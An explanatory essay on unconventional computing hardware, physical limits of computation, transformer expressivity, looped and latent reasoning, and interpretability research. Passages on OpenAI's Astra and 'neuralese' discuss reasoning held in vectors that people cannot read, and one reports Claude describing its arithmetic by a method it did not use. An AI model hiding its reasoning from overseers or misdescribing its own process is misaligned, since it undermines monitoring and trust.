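*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), from a Princeton team, trained a neural network to predict how any flat pattern of metal would affect a signal. The network replaced slow physical simulations, so a search program could try many more patterns. The program designed the metal structure at the output of a power amplifier, and the team built and measured the whole amplifier.

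A group at the University of Southern California designs chips with a program that flips a random pixel in one of up to seven metal layers, simulates the circuit and keeps the change if performance improves. The program uses no machine learning. Gruet (2026) explains in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* that generating enough training data would have taken decades, because a single component has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts. A commercial factory has made the chips.

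The third amplifier in the table is a larger prototype from *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026). Efficiency here is roughly the share of electrical power that becomes radio output, though the teams defined it differently.

| Amplifier | Frequency | Peak efficiency | Output power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, deep learning | 30–94 GHz | 16–24.7% | 0.05–0.09 watts |
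| USC, random search | Millimetre-wave, as in car radar | Over 30% | Not reported |
| Doherty prototype, deep learning | 1.9–2.5 GHz | 51–63% | About 25 watts |

These figures don't show which method is better, because efficiency is much harder to achieve at high frequencies. Accounts of how the Princeton designs compare with human ones differ. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. According to Electronics For You, the layouts matched and sometimes outperformed the work of experienced engineers.

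Vinay Chenna, who developed the USC method, told Gruet that his group has no explanation for why the shapes work. This is less mysterious than Thompson's case, because the USC program used a simulator to choose the layouts, so engineers can predict their behavior from known physics. But they lack a simpler explanation that would help them design the next chip by hand. Strange shapes may not always be necessary. A 2026 paper listed in Princeton University's directory of its chip papers describes a system for designing receiver amplifiers in styles ranging from "classical" to "non-intuitive".

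### Analog, photonic, neuromorphic and thermodynamic machines

Engineers are also building computers that differ from ordinary chips by design. Most are meant to save energy on the operations that neural networks use most.

Analog chips represent numbers as continuous quantities, such as currents. The current through a component equals the voltage multiplied by the component's conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. If voltages of 2 and 3 are applied to conductances of 4 and 5, the shared wire carries 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23 units of current, so the circuit does two multiplications and an addition in one step. The conductances can also store a neural network's weights, which saves the energy an ordinary chip spends moving weights from memory to the processor. *ISSCC 2026* (2026), a list of papers from a chip conference, includes an in-memory circuit of this type that does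 up to 90.2 trillion operations per joule.

Photonic chips do similar arithmetic with light. A network of tiny beam splitters multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix as the light passes through. This is fast and loses little energy, but converting between light and electrical signals uses a lot. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that ran standard neural networks at 65.5 trillion operations a second, using about 80 watts.

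Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells send brief pulses. A circuit uses little energy until a pulse arrives, so the chips save the most energy when most of the network is inactive. Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons.

Thermodynamic computers compute with electrical noise, which ordinary chips use energy to suppress. The noise makes their circuits fluctuate at random, and engineers adjust the circuits to make some outcomes more likely than others. This suits programs that need random samples, such as image generators. The startup Extropic estimated in 2025 that such chips could match graphics chips on a simple image benchmark using about one ten-thousandth of the energy, but it based this figure on simulations of hardware it had not yet built.

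| Machine | What does the computing | What it can save | How an ordinary computer gets the same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog | Currents or voltages | Moving data to and from memory | Arithmetic with enough digits |
| Photonic | Interfering light | Time and energy in matrix multiplication | Arithmetic with enough digits |
| Neuromorphic | Pulses | Energy while the circuits are quiet | Calculating when each pulse occurs |
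| Thermodynamic | Electrical noise | Energy for generating random samples | Random bits and arithmetic |

These machines, like neural networks with real-number weights, would compute a new function only if their components had unlimited precision, which noise prevents. Broersma and colleagues cite a 1986 version of the Church-Turing thesis for analogue machines, which holds that a digital computer can simulate any analogue computer with finite resources.

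Unfamiliar hardware doesn't seem to make NP-complete problems easy either. Broersma and colleagues argue that an analogue machine would need exponentially growing precision to solve them quickly. They also point out that electrical power grows in proportion to the number of operations per second, so using less energy per operation only delays the point at which an exponential computation requires too much power.

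### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Before erasure, a bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is always 0. The laws of physics don't let two different states of an isolated system turn into the same state, so the difference has to go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of nearby molecules. This produces heat of at least

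k_B T ln 2

for each bit, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The 2026 memory circuit uses about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, four million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But an arithmetic operation handles many bits. If it had to erase a thousand of them, the circuit would use about 4,000 times the minimum for that operation.

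Ordinary logic gates erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Reversible computing avoids this loss by using gates that always give different outputs for different inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It flips the third bit if the first two are both 1 and otherwise changes nothing. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two.

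| Bits before | Bits after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Every row ends differently, so nothing is lost, and applying the gate again restores the starting bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps are enough for any computation. The obvious difficulty is that the machine fills up with intermediate results, and erasing them would cost energy. Bennett's solution has three steps:

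1. Run the computation with reversible gates and keep all the intermediate results.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards, which returns everything except the copy to its starting state.

Suppose a computation takes a trillion steps and gives a 1,000-bit answer. If it erased one bit per step, it would produce at least 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules of heat at room temperature. With Bennett's method, the only bits that ever need erasing are the 1,000 in the answer, so the minimum heat is a billion times lower.

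Landauer's limit therefore applies to erasure and not to computing itself. Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that John von Neumann wrongly supposed that every logical step must release this much heat. Real reversible machines still need energy, because correcting errors means erasing bits, and circuits waste more heat when they switch quickly. Running backwards takes extra time, and storing intermediate results takes extra memory. Researchers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones, and the startup Vaire has been developing commercial chips that recover part of the energy they use. A reversible machine can't compute any function that an ordinary computer can't, since any laptop can apply a Toffoli gate.

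### The speed limit set by energy

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a physical system can change. To carry out a step such as flipping a bit, a computer must move from one state to another that a measurement could reliably distinguish from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that this takes a time of at least

πħ / 2E,

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

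A qubit shows where the formula comes from. If it has equal amplitudes, 1/√2 and 1/√2, for two energy levels, 0 and 2E, its average energy is E. The second amplitude rotates relative to the first at a rate proportional to the gap between the levels. After a time of πħ/2E, it has made half a turn and become −1/√2. Multiplying the matching amplitudes of the old and new states and adding the results gives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which means that a measurement can always tell the two states apart. The theorem shows that no other system with the same average energy can reach such a distinguishable state faster.

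If every operation requires such a change, a computer with energy E can do at most 2E/πħ operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one gets a smaller share of the energy. Lloyd notes that some laboratory quantum gates already reach the limit for the small energies they use.

### The Bekenstein bound

Energy and size together limit memory. In the early 1980s Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

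2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. A sphere with a volume of one litre has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the bound for one kilogram in one litre is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole actually reaches the bound. A one-kilogram black hole would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus and could hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

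These limits don't all have the same support.

| Limit | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum heat | Standard statistical physics, for surroundings at a fixed temperature |
| Margolus-Levitin minimum time | A theorem of quantum mechanics |
| Bekenstein's maximum information | A theorem in some settings where gravity is weak, and black-hole physics elsewhere |
| Maximum operations per second | The Margolus-Levitin theorem and further assumptions about what counts as an operation |

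In 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan challenged the claim in the last row by describing idealised quantum systems that could compute arbitrarily fast with a fixed amount of energy. These systems don't violate the Margolus-Levitin theorem, because it limits the time a system needs to reach a state fully distinguishable from its current one, and Jordan argued that a computational step can take less time than that. He concluded that deriving a limit on computing speed also requires assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals can travel.

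### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, combined these limits to describe an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass became energy available for computing, it could do

2 × (9 × 10¹⁶) / (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰

operations a second. Lloyd estimates its memory at about 2 × 10³¹ bits. This is far below the Bekenstein bound, because he calculated how much information radiation with that energy could hold in one litre.

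Nobody knows how to build such a machine. With all its memory in use, it would resemble a plasma at about 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

Lloyd also considers a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter, which would contain about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. He sees no physical reason why a device could not store one bit per atom. By comparison, a one-terabyte drive holds 8 × 10¹² bits. If each nucleus stored one bit and the electrical forces between particles carried out the operations, the computer could do about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

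### What those machines could not do

Suppose a formula has n yes-or-no variables and the ultimate laptop searches for a solution by trying every setting. There are 2ⁿ settings. Assume, generously, that testing one takes a single operation. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.35 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so in that time the laptop could test

5.4 × 10⁵⁰ × 4.35 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁶⁸

settings. This is slightly more than 2²²⁷, so the laptop could finish the search for 227 variables but not for 228. The table makes the same calculation for slower machines. The second row assumes that a whole computer could match the efficiency of the 2026 memory circuit, which is optimistic.

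| Machine | Operations per second | Variables it could search in the age of the universe |
|---|---|---|
| One billion operations a second | 10⁹ | 88 |
| 1,000 watts at the 2026 circuit's efficiency | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 114 |
| Lloyd's computer made of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 191 |
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 227 |

The ultimate laptop is about 6 × 10³³ times as fast as the 1,000-watt machine, so physics allows far faster hardware. In an exhaustive search, that speed would let it handle only 113 more variables in the same time. Turning all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, roughly 10⁵³ kilograms, into such laptops would add about 176 more.

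Better algorithms can solve larger formulas. The best practical methods for 3-SAT take about 1.31ⁿ steps, so if each step were one operation, the ultimate laptop could handle about 580 variables instead of 227. Grover's quantum search would roughly double the original 227. Many of the formulas that engineers need to solve also have regular patterns that a program can exploit, and ordinary computers already solve some of these with millions of variables.

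## What neural networks compute inside, and what other architectures could add

An AI system can also compute differently without new hardware by using a different neural network design. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer's architecture (the arrangement of its operations) limits what it can compute in one pass, and many proposed architectures are meant to loosen that limit.

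### One pass through a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In one pass it works out a probability for every token that could come next:

1. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and adds information about the token's position.
2. In the attention step, each position gives itself and every earlier position a score. The scores become weights that add up to 1, and the position takes a weighted average of information from all those positions.
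3. In the feed-forward step, each position's vector goes through a small network of its own. This multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies by another matrix.
4. The model adds the result of each step to the vectors, then repeats steps 2 and 3 in the next layer with different weights.
5. After the last layer, it converts the final position's vector into probabilities.

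A position with a score of s gets an attention weight proportional to e^s. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%.

A transformer layer processes every position at the same time, so transformers train quickly on chips with thousands of processors. But a transformer uses the same number of layers for a ten-token question as for a 100,000-token one.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC0 in one pass. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve, using AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between an input and the output, and constant depth means that this chain doesn't grow with the length of the input. Such a circuit can compute the averages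 and multiplications in each layer of a transformer. Since the number of layers is fixed, a circuit for the whole pass also has constant depth. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to point to any position in the text.

### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input is a long list of swaps. If the ball starts under cup 2 and the swaps are 2 with 4, 1 with 4, and 1 with 3, the ball moves to 4, then 1, then 3. Following the ball one swap at a time takes as many steps as there are swaps.

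In 1986 David Barrington proved that this kind of problem is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates can solve. Most theorists believe NC1 is larger than TC0. If so, no single pass of a transformer can follow the ball through arbitrarily many swaps. Constant depth is enough for four cups or fewer.

This limit is partly a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller even than P. The limit also applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. A transformer with enough layers can solve quite long cup problems by combining swaps in pairs. For example, swapping 2 with 4 and then 1 with 4 is equivalent to a single rearrangement that moves a ball from 1 to 4, from 2 to 1 and from 4 to 2. The resulting rearrangements can be paired again in the next round,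 so eight swaps take three rounds and a million take twenty.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated the effect of added depth. They also considered the problem of determining whether two points in a graph are connected.

| Layers | Longest list of swaps | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 | 128 points |
| 80 | 440,000 | 2.1 billion points |

These figures show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. But in the researchers' experiments, the depth that trained transformers needed for problems like the one with the cups grew roughly as the theory predicts. Making the network wider is far less effective, because the width of a transformer with fixed depth would have to grow faster than any polynomial, unless TC0 contains these problems after all.

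### What chain of thought adds

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens runs its whole network 1,000 times in sequence. For the cup problem, the model can write the ball's position after every swap, so each pass only has to work out the effect of one swap.

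The table combines theorems from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta describe. The exact results depend on details such as how the attention step turns scores into weights.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Order log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
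| Order n | Everything a Turing machine can do in order n steps, but nothing that needs much more than n² |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

To imitate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the symbol written, the move and the new state. The difficulty is that the tape doesn't exist anywhere in the transformer, so each pass has to work out which symbol the machine is reading:

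1. Add up the moves so far to find the machine's position. After right, right and left, it is one square to the right of where it started.
2. Use attention to find the last time the machine was on that square, which here was its second step.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote in that step. If it never visited the square before, read the symbol from the original input.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens. It can compute one gate at a time and look up earlier results in its own text.

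### Memory outside the model

Real models can read only a limited amount of text at once. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and can read 1,000 at a time, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, which is a finite number. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that such a model without random choices is a finite automaton, which is weaker than a Turing machine.

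Schuurmans connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory that it could read from and write to. With a set of prompts and no change to the model's weights, the combined system exactly simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, using the memory as the tape.

One objection was that ordinary software outside the model helped to interpret its output. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that this software isn't needed. The model reads two neighbouring symbols near the start of a long string, adds its output to the far end, and moves along by one symbol. The string serves as the memory. With 2,027 rules for which symbols to add, this process can simulate the same universal machine, and a version of Google's Gemini applied every rule correctly. A language model that can keep writing for ever and return to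 what it wrote is therefore Turing-complete, meaning that it can compute every computable function.

### Looped and recurrent designs

Instead of writing more text, a model can run some of its layers several times. In a looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth transformer, a block of layers takes its own output as its next input. If F is the block and h the set of vectors, each loop computes

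h_next = F(h),

with the same weights every time. The network gets deeper without needing any more memory for weights.

A transformer that loops its layers a fixed number of times stays in TC0, because its total depth is still constant. To gain more power, it needs a number of loops that grows with the input. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that order log n loops are enough for the cup problem, whereas a chain of thought would need more than order log n tokens.

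*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) studies models that also have polynomially many blank tokens as working space. As the number of loops grows through higher powers of log n, the problems these models can solve approach NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) gives a general reason for the upper limit. If a circuit of depth d can compute one loop, stacking r copies of it computes r loops with a depth of about r × d.

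Most theorists believe that P contains problems outside NC, which would mean that chain of thought with polynomially many tokens is more powerful than a small number of loops. But the tokens must be generated one after another. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) notes that a looped transformer can also do any polynomial-time computation if it runs polynomially many loops. It then takes just as long, because the loops also run one after another.

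Older recurrent networks read one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory. They can follow the ball easily but are slow to train, because each update depends on the last. Some newer recurrent designs avoid this delay by using simpler updates, but several of them have the same TC0 limit as transformers. RWKV-7, a 2025 design, has updates complex enough to solve the cup problem while still allowing parallel training. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in 2022 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. RWKV-7 doesn't refute this, because combining its updates in parallel takes more rounds as the text gets longer.

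### What the experiments measured

Theorems about expressive power show what a model could do with some choice of weights. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reviews what looped language models do after training. In one experiment it describes, two models each trained on 250 billion tokens and ran 24 layers per pass, but one did so by using a 12-layer block twice.

| Model | Distinct layers | Maths word problems | Perplexity |
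|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 12 | 34.3 | 7.90 |
| Ordinary | 24 | 29.3 | 7.40 |

The looped model was better at maths but worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity, perhaps because it had half as many layer weights for storing facts. In another experiment, replacing distinct layers with four loops of shared ones also made predictions worse. A third design, which repeats only an early block of layers, improved predictions with the same amount of computation per pass. Looping therefore makes good use of a fixed number of weights, but it doesn't always make up for having fewer.

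Training matters too. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, scored 71.6% on a standard set of 500 maths problems when reinforcement learning adjusted only its last loop's predictions, and 86.0% when it rewarded all the loops, with the same limit on answer length.

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) describes recording a model's internal vector after every loop. On some problems, the vector cycled through a small set of states, much as a simple automaton would. The model had found a familiar kind of algorithm, although a transformer's internal vector is an unusual place to run one.

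### Reasoning in vectors

Looping is one form of latent reasoning, in which a model keeps its intermediate steps as vectors instead of text. Another form feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input instead of using it to choose a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536 bits, although a network can't use all of them reliably.

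In late 2024 researchers at Meta tried this with GPT-2, a small language model, and called the method Coconut. On logic puzzles that require searching through many possible deductions, it got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for ordinary chain of thought. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a token commits the model to one. On school maths problems, though, Coconut scored 34.1% and ordinary chain of thought 42.9%. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes newer methods that refine a whole block of such vectors together instead of producing them one by one.

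At least one frontier model probably uses loops. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built them into GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that only part of the architecture uses the technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses loops.

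If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down most of a long piece of reasoning, and doubling the depth leaves a single pass in TC0. Astra does write shorter chains of thought than earlier models. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that this is because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, not because of the loops (*万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, republished in Chinese by 华尔街见闻). OpenAI has not published enough about the architecture for outsiders to check.

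### A network that adds by rotating

Even without latent reasoning, a neural network computes with vectors inside each pass, and it may use them in ways its designers never intended. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Its training examples contained only pairs of numbers and the right answers.

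The real network used a modulus of 113, but a modulus of 5 shows the method. Place the numbers 0 to 4 round a circle, 72° apart. To compute 3 + 4, which is 7 and wraps round to 2:

1. Turn each number into an angle. 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°.
2. Represent each angle by its cosine and sine. These are −0.809 and −0.588 for 3, and 0.309 and −0.951 for 4.
3. Combine them with the identities taught in school trigonometry:
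   - cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = −0.25 − 0.559 = −0.809
   - sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588 (after rounding)
4. These belong to the angle 144°, so the two rotations have been added. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(144° − 72° × c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

With larger moduli, neighbouring answers get almost equal scores. With a modulus of 113, the best answer scores 1 and the next best 0.998. The network widens this gap by using several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, and adding up the scores. In the small example, adding the scores from a second circle, with 144° between consecutive numbers, makes the best answer stand out much more clearly.

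| Possible answer | Score, 72° steps | Score, 144° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The researchers found that the network relied on five speeds. Removing those ruined its answers, while removing all the others did no harm. Another team later found that networks with slightly different designs sometimes learn to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

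Hardly anyone would add small numbers this way, but the mathematics is centuries old, and the Fourier transform uses the same circles. The function, the algorithm and the representation were all already part of human mathematics. Finding them together inside a network trained only on sums was new.

### How Claude adds

Large language models do something similar. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles for features such as the last digit.

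The same year, Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, computes 36 + 59. Its researchers replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation, followed which features activated which others, and checked the result by changing features in the original model. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, for example between 88 and 97. The other uses something like a memorised table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, which leaves 95 as the only possible answer in that range.

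When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. People explain addition that way in its training text, but the network had used a different method. The features for 6 + 9 also became active in other settings, such as predicting the year in a journal reference from the volume number.

In October 2025, Anthropic researchers described how the same model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to count characters itself. It represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions. Parts of the network rotate this curve relative to a second curve that represents the line's width, and the two line up when little space is left. These are unusual ways to count and compare, but a short program could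 do the same job.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Other internal representations might hold knowledge that people lack. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in a study that appeared in 2023 and in a journal in 2025, tried to extract ideas from its network that chess players didn't already have:

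1. They looked for directions in the network's internal vectors that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. Each direction was a candidate concept.
2. They used example positions to teach each concept to a weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if this helped the weaker version choose moves in new positions.
3. They discarded concepts that patterns from human games explained as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

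Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for a set of puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher after studying the moves, by 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points.

The gains are encouraging but uncertain, because each stage had only about a dozen puzzles and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The method also favoured concepts that are easy to teach, because it had already discarded those that another network couldn't learn from examples. The players saw only moves, without explanations, so they may have learned to recognise good plans without being able to state the concept.

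### Superposition

A network's representations are hard to read partly because a single neuron rarely stands for one thing and may respond to several unrelated topics. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, usually corresponds to a direction involving many neurons. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

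In 2022, Anthropic researchers trained tiny networks to show how this works. In one network, five features shared two neurons by pointing in directions 72° apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the combined vector points in that feature's direction. Suppose it ignores any reading below 0.4.

| Feature | Reading when only A is present | Reading when A and C are present |
|---|---|---|
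| A | 1 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.5 |

When only A is present, the network detects it correctly. When A and C are both present, it misses them and detects B, which is absent. If each feature is present independently in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together only about once in a thousand inputs, so the arrangement works well. The number of directions nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a network with more neurons has room for many more features.

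Superposition lets a network store information more efficiently but makes that information harder to read. Researchers try to undo it by training a second network to rebuild the first one's vectors from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responded to pictures of it. Many of the other features have no obvious name.

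### What a new architecture could change

Designers can change how many steps a model takes in each pass, how much computation each step requires, and how easily people can read the steps.

| Change | Example | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More steps per pass | Looped transformers | Harder problems without writing text | Each pass takes longer |
| Cheaper steps | Recurrent networks with a fixed-size memory | Long texts need much less computation | The memory can't hold everything in a long text |
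| Less readable steps | Latent reasoning | More information carried between steps | People can't follow the reasoning directly |

Steps that require less computation could matter most for long inputs. With 100,000 tokens, attention compares about five billion pairs of positions many times in every layer, while a recurrent network makes only 100,000 updates per layer. But a recurrent network with a million bits of memory can't reproduce an arbitrary text that contains more than a million bits of information, whereas a transformer can still access the original.

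None of these changes would let a model compute a new function, because an ordinary computer can simulate them all. A better architecture could only reach the same answers in fewer steps, or with steps that take less computation or are easier to learn.

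## Whether humans could understand or check an unfamiliar computation

Researchers have worked out how a small network uses rotations to add numbers, and grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. Philosophers disagree about whether people could understand every unfamiliar computation with enough effort. Complexity theorists have given more exact answers to the separate question of how much someone can verify about a computation without understanding it.

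### Universal explainers and cognitive closure

David Deutsch, the physicist who proposed the universal quantum computer, argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any other being can. His argument has roughly three premises:

1. A brain with enough paper can carry out any computation that another mind or machine can.
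2. Understanding is a kind of computation.
3. People create new explanations by guessing and criticising, and this can work on any subject.

If he is right, a superintelligent AI might think faster than people and remember more, but people could make up the difference with time and tools.

The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that theory. Monkeys, for example, can never grasp the theory of electrons. Human minds also evolved with particular ways of forming concepts, so McGinn saw no reason to expect that they could grasp everything. He thought the link between brains and consciousness was natural but that humans could never understand it.

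Daniel Dennett objected that McGinn's comparison with monkeys is misleading, because a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone answer them. People can at least ask how brains produce consciousness. This objection weakens McGinn's comparison but doesn't show that people can ask every question.

Deutsch's third premise is also open to doubt. A phone can run any program that fits in its memory, but its calculator app can't play chess. Similarly, a brain that could run any program might be running one that can't reach certain ideas. Deutsch would reply that learning changes the program, but no theorem settles whether human learning can change it enough to reach those ideas.

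### Following a program by hand

Deutsch's first premise holds, because a person with a pencil can do whatever Turing's clerk does. But a person can follow every step of a program without understanding why it works. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rule book. Many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion that computers don't understand language either, but fewer dispute that the man himself has learned no Chinese.

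A lifetime is also too short to work through a large computation by hand. Someone who did one operation a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would finish about 2.5 billion operations, which a laptop can do in a few seconds. A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations to produce one token, which would take more than 6,000 years at one operation a second.

People therefore have to find explanations that are much shorter than the computation. Programmers do this whenever they take over someone else's code. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, recalls studying this in the 1980s by analysing what programmers said aloud as they worked on unfamiliar software. He hopes the findings might carry over to AI-written proofs, since Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker.

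### When no shorter description exists

A short explanation doesn't always exist, though even data that looks random can have one. A million digits of π, for example, have low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints them) because a program of a few hundred characters can print them all.

Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs with fewer than n bits, so at least one string has no shorter program. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

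A function that takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no answer can be written as a table with 2²⁰ entries, or about a million bits. For nearly all such functions, no program is much shorter than the table. Someone could look up any answer, but there would be no underlying pattern to understand.

This limit applies to AI systems too, because they couldn't find a shorter description either. People and AI would differ in cases where the shortest description is too long for a person to remember but fits in a machine's memory. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that a person retains about a billion bits over a lifetime. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 trillion bits. Nobody knows how far compression could shrink those weights without changing what the model does.

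No general method can determine whether a computation has a simple account, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints that string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. So when people fail to find a simple account of a computation, they usually can't tell whether one exists.

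### Testing a prover with two networks

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding or explaining it. Someone can prove that two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes by listing which node matches which. Proving that two networks are different is harder, because there is no such list to show.

In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a verifier with very little computing power to check that two networks have different structures. The verifier questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may be lying. For example, a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles have different structures, even though both have six nodes and six links, and every node has two links.

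1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks at random.
2. The verifier shuffles the names of its nodes and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the network that the verifier picked.
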